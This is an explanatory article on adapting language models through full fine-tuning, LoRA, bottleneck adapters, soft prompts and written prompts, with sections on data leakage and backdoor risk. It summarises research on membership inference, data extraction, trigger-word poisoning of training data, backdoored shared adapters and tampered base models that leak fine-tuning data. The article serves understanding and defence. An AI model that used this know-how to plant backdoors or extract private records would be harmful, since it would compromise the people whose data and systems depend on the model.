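# Fine-tuning, adapters and prompts for language models: how each works and how it affects data leakage and backdoor risk

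## What adapting a language model involves and what can go wrong

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that" as the next token. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and calculates again.

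The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the training program goes through an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and computes a loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if that probability was 0.44, and 2.53 if it was 0.08. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this until the predictions are good. The result is a base model. Many publishers also train the model to follow instructions before they release it, but it is still the base model for a user who has to adapt it to a particular job.

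Adapting a language model means fitting it to a particular job, and there are three main ways to do it. Full fine-tuning continues training the model on examples of the job and can change every weight. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user trains on those examples while the base model's weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Prompting changes the input instead of the weights, by adding written instructions, worked examples (in-context learning) or a soft prompt, which is a series of trained vectors used in place of words.

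Jurafsky and Martin point out that a written prompt changes only the context and the model's internal activity. A developer can therefore remove a private example from every later answer by deleting it from the prompt. Deleting a record after the model has trained on it does not have that effect, because training has already changed the weights.

### How private data leaks

The data people use to adapt a model, such as patient letters, bank transactions and support tickets, is often more sensitive than web text. It is also more exposed to leakage. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attribute this to dataset size and the number of training passes. A fine-tuning set is far smaller than a pretraining set, and training often goes through it repeatedly, whereas it usually goes over a pretraining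 document only a few times.

Membership inference is the milder form of leakage. The attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the data used for adaptation. This can still do harm. If a clinic adapted the model on letters about one disease, for example, learning that a patient's letter was in the data would amount to learning the diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source, and the attacker has to say which it is.

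The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and answers "member" if it is low, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But a stock phrase such as "thank you for your letter" is easy for any model to predict, so its loss is low whether or not it was in the data. Stronger attacks therefore compare the adapted model with a reference model, often the base model, and look for records whose probability rose more than their ordinary wording would explain.

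Extraction goes further, in that the attacker gets the model to output all or part of a record it was adapted on. The attacker may start with only the record's opening words, or with nothing. It is easy to overstate how often this happens, because a correct copy is not in itself evidence of memorization. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a capable model will repeat any passage that a user pastes in and asks it to repeat. They therefore run the same procedure on similar text that was not in training. In a test on a base model's pretraining data, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the last 10 tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on, but also of 1.84% of comparable passages it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable text.

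Memorization does not guarantee extraction either. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a passage from a book could have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ and still be unusually probable compared with passages from a matched book outside the training data. No attacker could send enough queries to obtain such a passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorized text "extractable" only if a realistic number of queries is almost certain to produce it.

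### Scoring a membership attack

A membership attack usually gives each record a score, with higher meaning "more likely a member". The user of the attack then picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose two attacks each score four members and four non-members, with these invented results:

| | Scores of members | Scores of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 9, 8, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 2, 1 |
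| Attack B | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 9, 3, 2, 1 |

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Here, four members and four non-members make 16 pairs. Under attack A, the members with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all four non-members, and those with 4 and 3 each outscore two. The member therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Under attack B, each member outscores three of the four non-members, so the AUC is also 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack would give 1.0.

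By this measure the attacks are equally good, but they differ if the attacker wants no false alarms. Attack A can then identify two of the four members with a threshold just above 7. Attack B needs a threshold above 9, which is too high to identify any of them.

The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate shows this difference. For a false positive rate of 1%, a tester with 1,000 non-members sets the threshold so that 10 of them fall above it, then counts the members above it. If 150 of 1,000 members fall above the threshold, the true positive rate is 15%, compared with 1% for guessing.

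The false positive rate has to be low because most candidates are usually not members. If 100 members are hidden in a list of 10,000 names, a 15% true positive rate correctly flags 15 people, but a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 99, so most of the people flagged are not members. Some studies therefore also report the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Real attacks show the same gap. Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss attack on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. An attack with an excellent AUC can also look weaker at a strict threshold. Ilić and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after full fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and reached an AUC of 0.98. Their attack found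 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but only 14.0% at 0.1%.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, suppose a film website trains a classifier to label reviews "positive" or "negative", and someone has added poisoned examples to the training data. These reviews start with the meaningless word "cf" and are all labelled "positive", even when the text is damning. Training lowers the loss on these examples as on any others, and it can do so by teaching the model to associate "cf" with "positive". *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists "cf" among the rare-word triggers that researchers have used.

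The website now tests its classifier on 1,000 ordinary reviews and finds 940 correct labels, as many as an untampered classifier would get. This 94% is the clean accuracy. Somebody who knew the trigger could also put "cf" in front of each of 500 negative reviews and count how many the classifier labels "positive". If it labels 490 that way, the attack success rate is 98%. The website has no reason to run that test, since it does not know the trigger. For the same reason, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor. They also test words that resemble the trigger, to check that these do not activate the backdoor by accident and reveal the attack.

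Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. In *Last One Standing*, an early comparison of LoRA, soft prompts and in-context learning, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the trigger into every test input, including those whose correct label was already the one the attacker wanted. If half the reviews in a test set already have that label, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would still show an attack success rate of about 50%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for an untampered model.

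Triggers can be odd words, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also describe long text templates, topics and changes of language used as triggers. In a model that writes text, the hidden behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, can be more serious than a wrong label. Li and colleagues distinguish this from safety drift, in which further training changes what a model refuses in general, without a trigger.

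### Who could cause harm

What an attacker can do depends on what they control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes control over training data, the model, documents that a system fetches while it runs, and queries. Fetched documents can carry hostile instructions whether or not anyone has adapted the model, so they matter less when choosing an adaptation method. Five kinds of people and companies could have one or more of the other three kinds of control over an adapted model.

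An attacker who can only send the model text and read its output can still attempt membership inference and extraction, though much depends on how detailed the output is. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs the probability of each token and a copy of the base model or a similar public one. A service that returns only text blocks that attack, but it does not rule out extraction, which needs only text. Prompting carries the membership inference risk too, because an attacker can test whether an example is in the prompt, as Wen and colleagues did. Someone with only query access cannot plant a backdoor but can activate an existing one by typing its trigger.

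A data contributor controls only some of the training examples. This might be a contractor who writes sample answers or the owner of a web page that ends up in a dataset. According to Li and colleagues, most research on fine-tuning attacks assumes this kind of attacker. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Because the poisoning happened during pretraining, a contributor could in principle affect people who later fine-tune the model, even if they vet all of their own examples.

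The publisher of a base model sets all its weights before the user adapts it. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have built backdoors into pretrained models that survived the user's own fine-tuning. A publisher can also tamper with a model to expose the user's data. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes a tampered base model that makes the fine-tuned model leak details of its training data. The attacker waits until the victim opens the model to the public, then runs membership inference. In a separate paper with the same title, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning records. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's creator can later extract fine-tuning data with only query access. Training on one's own machines therefore does not protect against a dishonest publisher who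 can query the finished model.

An adapter is smaller than a full model, but its weights still affect the model's output once a user loads them. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a backdoored adapter to a sharing site and waits for people to download it, with no need to interfere in anyone's training. The main danger to the user is the backdoor rather than data leakage, because an adapter run unchanged contains traces of the publisher's data, not the user's.

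The company hosting a model receives whatever users send, so it can see private data without any attack. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, describe three leaks that can occur when a business builds a prompt from private records for a model that another company runs. The host receives the records while the business prepares the prompt, the host later receives customers' questions, and the answers can reveal something about the records to customers. They examined four methods that limit the third leak with differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one record can affect the result. All four still exposed customers' questions to the host, and three also exposed large parts of the private records. Running an open model locally keeps both the questions and the records away from an outside host.

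These roles can overlap. A company that sells access to a closed model is usually both its publisher and its host, and a data contributor may later become an ordinary user who knows the trigger. The table shows where each method leaves a route open, not how likely anyone is to use it. The last column applies only when another company runs the model.

| Method | Person who queries | Data contributor | Base model publisher | Adapter publisher | Hosting company |
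|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Leakage | Backdoor | Backdoor, leakage | None | Sees queries, and training data if it does the training |
| Adapter or soft prompt trained by the user | Leakage | Backdoor | Backdoor, possibly leakage | None | Sees queries, and training data if it does the training |
| Downloaded adapter, used unchanged | Leakage of the publisher's data only | Backdoor, through the publisher's data | Backdoor | Backdoor | Sees queries |
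| Written prompt with examples | Leakage of the examples | Backdoor, if outsiders supply examples | Backdoor | None | Sees queries and examples |

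## How full fine-tuning and adapters change a model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights that researchers often use, the list has 4,096 numbers. It passes through 32 layers, each of which multiplies it by several weight matrices. The attention matrices bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward matrices then process each token's list separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Adaptation methods differ in which of these matrices they change, or what they add to them.

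### One training update

Suppose a company adapts this model to answer support tickets. In full fine-tuning, one update has three steps:

1. The training program runs a ticket and its correct reply through the model and computes the loss on the reply.
2. It works backwards from the output layer to the bottom of the stack and computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
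3. An optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, which the user sets. With a learning rate of 0.00003, a weight of 0.5 with a positive gradient falls to about 0.49997. All 7 billion weights can move like this at every update. The program averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each update.

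If the company trains only the output layer, the forward calculation and the loss stay the same, but the backward pass stops after computing the gradients for that layer's weight matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the matrix has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million. To sort tickets into "urgent" and "routine", the company could replace it with a new output layer of 8,192 weights, 4,096 for each label. The layers below never change, so if their final list of numbers does not already distinguish urgent tickets from routine ones, the new output layer cannot separate them.

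Bottleneck adapters are small new layers that the user inserts between the model's existing layers. Each adapter shrinks a list of, say, 4,096 numbers to 64, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to 4,096 and adds it to the original list. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes that adapters start out close to an identity function, so the model at first behaves almost as before. The backward pass runs through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, but the optimiser updates only the adapters' weights.

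*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) tested bottleneck adapters in the language model BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The adapters scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning produced a separate copy of the model for each task, so covering all the tasks took nine times as many weights as BERT has. With adapters, the total was only 1.3 times as many. Adapters slow the model slightly because every input has to pass through the extra layers.

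### How LoRA works

LoRA leaves the layers in place and learns a correction to their matrices. For a weight matrix W₀ of the base model, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling constant that the user chooses. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. A compresses the incoming list to 16 numbers, B expands these back to 4,096, and the model adds the scaled result to W₀'s output.

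W₀ has 16,777,216 weights. A and B have 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, 0.78% as many as W₀ has. Doubling the rank doubles the number of weights trained.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so it is also zero at first, and the first update changes only B. A starts to change at the second update.

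A small example with a 2 by 2 matrix, a rank of 1, α/r = 1 and A = (1, 2) shows how this limits the change. To keep the arithmetic simple, the optimiser just subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. The gradients in the table are invented.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss for W | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Change to W under full fine-tuning | −0.03, +0.01 | −0.02, −0.04 |
| Change to W under LoRA | −0.01, −0.02 | −0.10, −0.20 |

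Full fine-tuning changes each weight independently. Under LoRA with a rank of 1, both rows of the change must be multiples of the same row, here (1, 2). The top right weight moves in the wrong direction, but the loss still falls because the other three weights move in the right direction and their combined effect is larger. A higher rank allows more independent patterns of change.

After training, the user can merge the adapter into the base model by computing (α/r)BA, a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adding it to W₀ and saving the sum. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same answers as the base model with the adapter attached. It is also as small and as fast as the base model alone. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, presents this lack of added delay as an advantage over bottleneck adapters. Bottleneck adapters cannot be merged this way because their nonlinear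 step cannot be expressed as a matrix.

### Memory and computation

Full fine-tuning is expensive mainly because of what the optimiser has to store. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes for each trained weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for each of Adam's two averages and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight. The precise copy is there because a change of 0.00003 to a weight of 0.5 would disappear in 16-bit rounding. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes. For a model with 7 billion weights and the shape of Llama 2 7B, this gives the following totals:

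| Method | Weights trained | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 112 GB |
| Output layer only | 131 million | 16 GB |
| Bottleneck adapters (width 64, two per layer) | 34 million | 14.5 GB |
| LoRA (rank 16, all matrices in the layers) | 40 million | 14.6 GB |
| LoRA on a 4-bit base model | 40 million | 4 GB |

These totals can't fall below the memory needed to hold the frozen weights. For the same reason, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained weights on the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 but only three times less memory.

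Quantised LoRA, or QLoRA, reduces the memory needed for the frozen weights by rounding each one to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits instead of 16. It spaces the values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have. A and B stay in 16-bit form so that training can still make fine adjustments, as *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) explains. *QLoRA* (2023) describes tuning a model of 33 billion weights on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory, and one of 65 billion on a single GPU with 48 GB. In the paper's tests, the 4-bit versions matched 16-bit full fine-tuning and LoRA.

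The totals in the table leave out the intermediate results stored for the backward pass, which can be large and grow with the length of the text and the size of the batch. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured the memory use of rank-8 LoRA on Llama 3 8B with batches of four examples. Fine-tuning used 30.9 GB with a 16-bit base model, about twice the size of the weights, and 8.3 GB with a 4-bit one.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications needed for one weight matrix. Full fine-tuning needs three rounds of them: one for the forward pass, one to pass gradients down to the layer below, and one to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips the third but adds a little work for A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, each LoRA update takes 67% of the computation of a full fine-tuning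 update.

LoRA adds work to the forward pass but removes the need to compute gradients for the frozen matrices. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, say that LoRA adds computation in training, most noticeably on a single GPU, but they do not subtract this saving. LoRA may also need more updates than full fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small model with rank-8 LoRA reached the same stage of training as full fine-tuning with 0.95 times the computation but 1.56 times the updates. At rank 64, it needed 0.85 times the computation and 1.13 times the updates. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run.

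### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying a range of learning rates for every setting. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to small adapters running out of capacity.

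A rough calculation suggests that the rank-16 adapter in the table could hold the information in about 80 million tokens. It has 40 million weights, earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and Thinking Machines estimates that a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token. The adapter may cope with more text than that when learning a general skill, which should take less capacity than memorising every token. By the same calculation, an adapter has ample room to memorise a small private dataset, but leakage tests are needed to show whether it does.

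The choice of which matrices get an adapter also matters. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many users did so. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learned more slowly, even with the same number of trained weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million trained weights did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no gain. In some tests, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

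Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers instead of showing it correct ones. With this method, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines had expected this because a right-or-wrong reward carries only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights.

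In a larger set of comparisons on business data, full fine-tuning had a consistent but very small lead over LoRA. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks. Full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. In a separate test on two of the models, rank 8 was clearly too small, rank 32 was close to rank 64, and rank 128 added almost nothing.

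The gap can be larger on harder material. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 350,000 reasoning examples in mathematics, programming and science, some of them very long. No version of LoRA at rank 64 or 256 beat full fine-tuning, even with a tenfold higher learning rate. This result fits the capacity explanation, but the batches of 128 examples may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage, given what Thinking Machines found about batch size.

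*Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ACL conference on language processing, gives a theoretical reason to expect a gap. It proves that full fine-tuning can produce every model an adapter method can, and some that the adapter method cannot. In the 2 by 2 example, full fine-tuning could have made the LoRA change, but rank-1 LoRA could not have made the full fine-tuning change. From this result, the paper derives limits on how much an adapter can change a model and how much the adapter gains from extra data.

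However, the proof covers only the solutions each method could reach, which may differ from those training finds. If an adapter can reach a good solution, the wider range of full fine-tuning brings no benefit. Accordingly, the results in Liu and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, vary by task. With Llama 2 7B, rank-8 LoRA scored 85.9% on writing database queries, against 86.6% for full fine-tuning, but only 22.9% against 30.0% on school mathematics problems. LoRA tended to do better with fewer than 20 training examples per class, and full fine-tuning with more than 20. The mathematics gap may partly reflect the low rank, since O'Neill and colleagues found rank 8 too small even for 5,000 examples.

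Liu and colleagues also tested the models on inputs altered to mislead them. RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, scored 90.0% on ordinary inputs with LoRA and 88.7% with full fine-tuning. On the altered inputs, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 36.6% compared with 30.9% for LoRA. The difference was much smaller for the larger RoBERTa model, which scored 55.4% with full fine-tuning and 54.0% with LoRA.

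### How the learning rate can reverse a comparison

LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different learning rates, so a comparison at a single shared rate puts one of them at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, but a wide range of rates worked almost equally well, which makes the exact ratio hard to determine. Their runs were also short, and Thinking Machines suggests a higher ratio for short runs.

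A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning can give the wrong winner even when the ratio between their learning rates is sensible. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-weight model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% over 15 runs each. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data, and both did best at a quarter of the original rate. In 15 new runs of each method, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%.

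That final lead is too small to matter, and Alderete and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. LoRA had lost more from the poor initial rate. At five times the conventional rate, its validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. Trying only one learning rate is therefore riskier with LoRA.

A poorly chosen learning rate can also make full fine-tuning look worse than it is. O'Neill and colleagues first fully fine-tuned an 80-billion-weight model at a learning rate 2.6 times higher than their rule recommended. After they corrected the rate, full fine-tuning's loss came within 0.003 of LoRA's.

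The same problem affects claims about improved versions of LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 earlier papers on such versions and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. One version, PiSSA, starts A and B from the strongest patterns in W₀ instead of from random numbers and zeros. Lee and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight model on mathematics with both methods, and the winner depended on the rate:

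| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

Testing only the lowest learning rate could make PiSSA look 50% better, but with each method at its best rate, the difference is 0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues tried ten methods, and the best scores were mostly within 1% to 2% of each other. A study by He and colleagues, with more than 3,000 experiments, similarly found that well-tuned ordinary LoRA matches or beats most of its variants.

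A learning rate also means little without the scaling constant, so someone who copies a rate from a paper needs to copy both. The best LoRA rate was 0.001 for O'Neill and colleagues, who multiplied BA by 0.5, and 0.00005 for Alderete and colleagues, who multiplied it by 16. The rates differ twentyfold, but rate times multiplier gives 0.0005 and 0.0008, which are much closer, although the models and tasks differed too.

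Tuning the learning rates can close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not always. Fireworks AI, a company that sells model training and hosting, trained a 9-billion-weight model to execute short programs in an invented language. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 31 points until the company tuned the learning rates. LoRA then got 475 of 480 programs exactly right, and full fine-tuning got 474. But when one model had to learn three tasks on the training budget for one, full fine-tuning beat the best adapter by 4.3 points. That result comes from a single run, and the company had not retuned full fine-tuning for the mixture of tasks.

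### Different weights behind similar scores

Two adapted models can be equally accurate and still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) used singular value decomposition to compare weight matrices before and after training. This method splits a matrix into directions ranked by strength. The strongest directions have the most influence on how the matrix transforms its input.

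Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the base model's strongest directions. LoRA often added strong new directions nearly at right angles to all the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call "intruder dimensions". In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent at rank 2,048 in the mathematics model, where LoRA's change looked much like full fine-tuning's.

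These new directions, called intruder dimensions, help explain why a model forgets. LoRA usually damaged the base model's general abilities less than full fine-tuning did, even when both worked equally well on the new task. But at a high learning rate, LoRA produced more intruder dimensions and could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. To test whether the intruder dimensions were the cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one mathematics model, this undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

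The damage accumulates if a user trains LoRA on one task, merges it, and trains a new adapter on the next. Over six successive tasks, RoBERTa lost its earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Keeping a separate, unmerged adapter for each task avoids this. Because of these structural differences, a leakage or backdoor result for full fine-tuning may also not hold for LoRA, even when the two models score the same.

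### What each method leaves behind

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new model. At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 GB, so separate models for ten jobs take up 140 GB. The rank-16 LoRA adapter from the memory table takes up about 80 MB, so ten adapters and one shared base model take up less than 15 GB. A bottleneck adapter is similarly small, and a retrained output layer for Llama 2 7B takes up about 260 MB. Each of these small files works only with the base model it was made for. Merging a LoRA adapter into its base model produces a model as large as a fully fine-tuned one.

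File size also affects the cost of running the model. One server can hold many LoRA adapters next to a single base model and apply a different one to each request. Fireworks AI points out that a fully fine-tuned model needs its own deployment. For a company with several specialised models, running these separate deployments can cost more than the training did.

People who use a hosting service may not have all of these options. Fireworks AI, which trains open models for customers, offers LoRA as a pay-per-token service and full fine-tuning on dedicated GPUs, at $10 per hour for each Nvidia B200. With a closed model, only the provider has the weights, so customers can train it only if the provider sells that service, using the methods and settings on offer. The trained model normally stays on the provider's servers, where the customer can query it but cannot inspect the weights. Unless the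 provider discloses its method, the customer cannot tell whether training changed the whole model or only added an adapter, and so cannot know which studies of leakage and backdoors apply.

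## How written prompts, examples and soft prompts steer a model

Customers who cannot see or train a model's weights can still adapt it by changing what they send it. To sort support tickets, for example, a company could use this prompt:

> Label each support ticket as urgent or routine.
>
> Ticket: The payment page has been down since this morning. Label: urgent
>
> Ticket: How do I change my profile picture? Label: routine
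>
> Ticket: Nobody in our office can log in. Label:

The first line is an instruction. The two labelled tickets are examples for in-context learning, and the last ticket is the one to sort. The model calculates probabilities for the next token as usual, and the company takes whichever of "urgent" and "routine" is more probable. For the next ticket, the company replaces only the last line.

The examples affect the answer through the attention layers, without changing the model's weights. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. At the final "Label:", the layer compares that position's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then uses these attention weights to average the tokens' values, including those from the example tickets, and outputs the result.

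Much of this effect is similar for every new input. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) describes earlier research in which examples shifted the model's internal numbers in nearly the same direction whatever the query was. Adding that shift while the model processed a prompt without examples reproduced much of their benefit. The paper also cites research that found examples help largely by showing the format and the possible labels. In the ticket prompt, the examples may do more to get a one-word answer than to teach the model what "urgent" means.

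Brown and colleagues drew attention to in-context learning in 2020 with GPT-3. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, their prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. The examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Finding a good prompt can take many attempts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practical tools look for a good prompt rather than the best one. *GEPA* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model reviews earlier attempts, proposes changes to the prompt and tests them. The tool beat a leading rival by 12% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

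### Soft prompts

The list of numbers, or vector, that a model starts with for each token is normally fixed, so a written prompt for Llama 2 7B can use only 32,000 different vectors. Training can set the vectors in a soft prompt to any values and, as with an adapter, leaves the base model frozen. The three main kinds of soft prompt all date from 2021:

- Prompt tuning, from Lester and colleagues, puts trained vectors in front of the input.
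- P-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, also adds vectors to the input, but a small neural network produces them and training adjusts that network.
- Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), adds trained keys and values to every attention layer.

In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a 20-vector soft prompt contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers. P-tuning also trains the small network, but the user needs only its output after training. A 5-position prefix has a key and a value for each position in every layer, or 5 × 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 1,310,720 trained numbers. At 16 bits per number, the soft prompt takes 0.16 MB and the prefix 2.6 MB, compared with about 80 MB for the rank-16 LoRA adapter in the previous section.

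A soft prompt can reproduce any written prompt, and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, but the reverse is not true. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tried each of LLaMA 7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. They varied a single soft vector instead and found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without exhausting the possibilities.

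This greater flexibility does not always improve results. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 2 7B to three kinds of text and measured its perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Sentences from data | Wikipedia text | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
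| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.52 | 8.27 | 4.51 |
| Prompt tuning, 8 vectors | 1.72 | 7.96 | 4.24 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | 1.64 | 7.59 | 4.16 |
| Prefix tuning, 5 positions | 1.98 | 11.04 | 6.34 |

Prompt tuning and P-tuning beat LoRA on two of the three datasets, while prefix tuning came last on all three. Hou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, which may have favoured some over others. Five positions may also be too few for summaries, since performance on summarisation in *Prefix-Tuning* rose until the prefix had 200 positions.

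### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov and colleagues proved that a prefix has a limited effect on an attention layer. For one attention head, which is one of the parallel units in the layer, and a prefix with one position, the new output is

t′ = (1 − a)t + av

Here t is the head's output without the prefix, a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and v is the prefix's trained value.

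Suppose that, at the end of the ticket prompt, a head gives 60% of its attention to "log", 30% to "Nobody" and 10% to "office". If a prefix takes 20% of the attention, these shares fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. "Log" still gets twice as much attention as "Nobody", and no prefix can change that ratio. The new output is 80% of the old one plus 20% of v. The ticket affects how much of v the head adds, but v itself is the same for every ticket, so the prefix adds only a bias, a push in a fixed direction.

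With a longer prefix, the push is a mixture of several trained values, so its direction could vary from one input to another, but Petrov and colleagues found that the mixture hardly changed. Full fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it can alter the 60:30:10 split itself. LoRA can do the same if the user applies it to those matrices.

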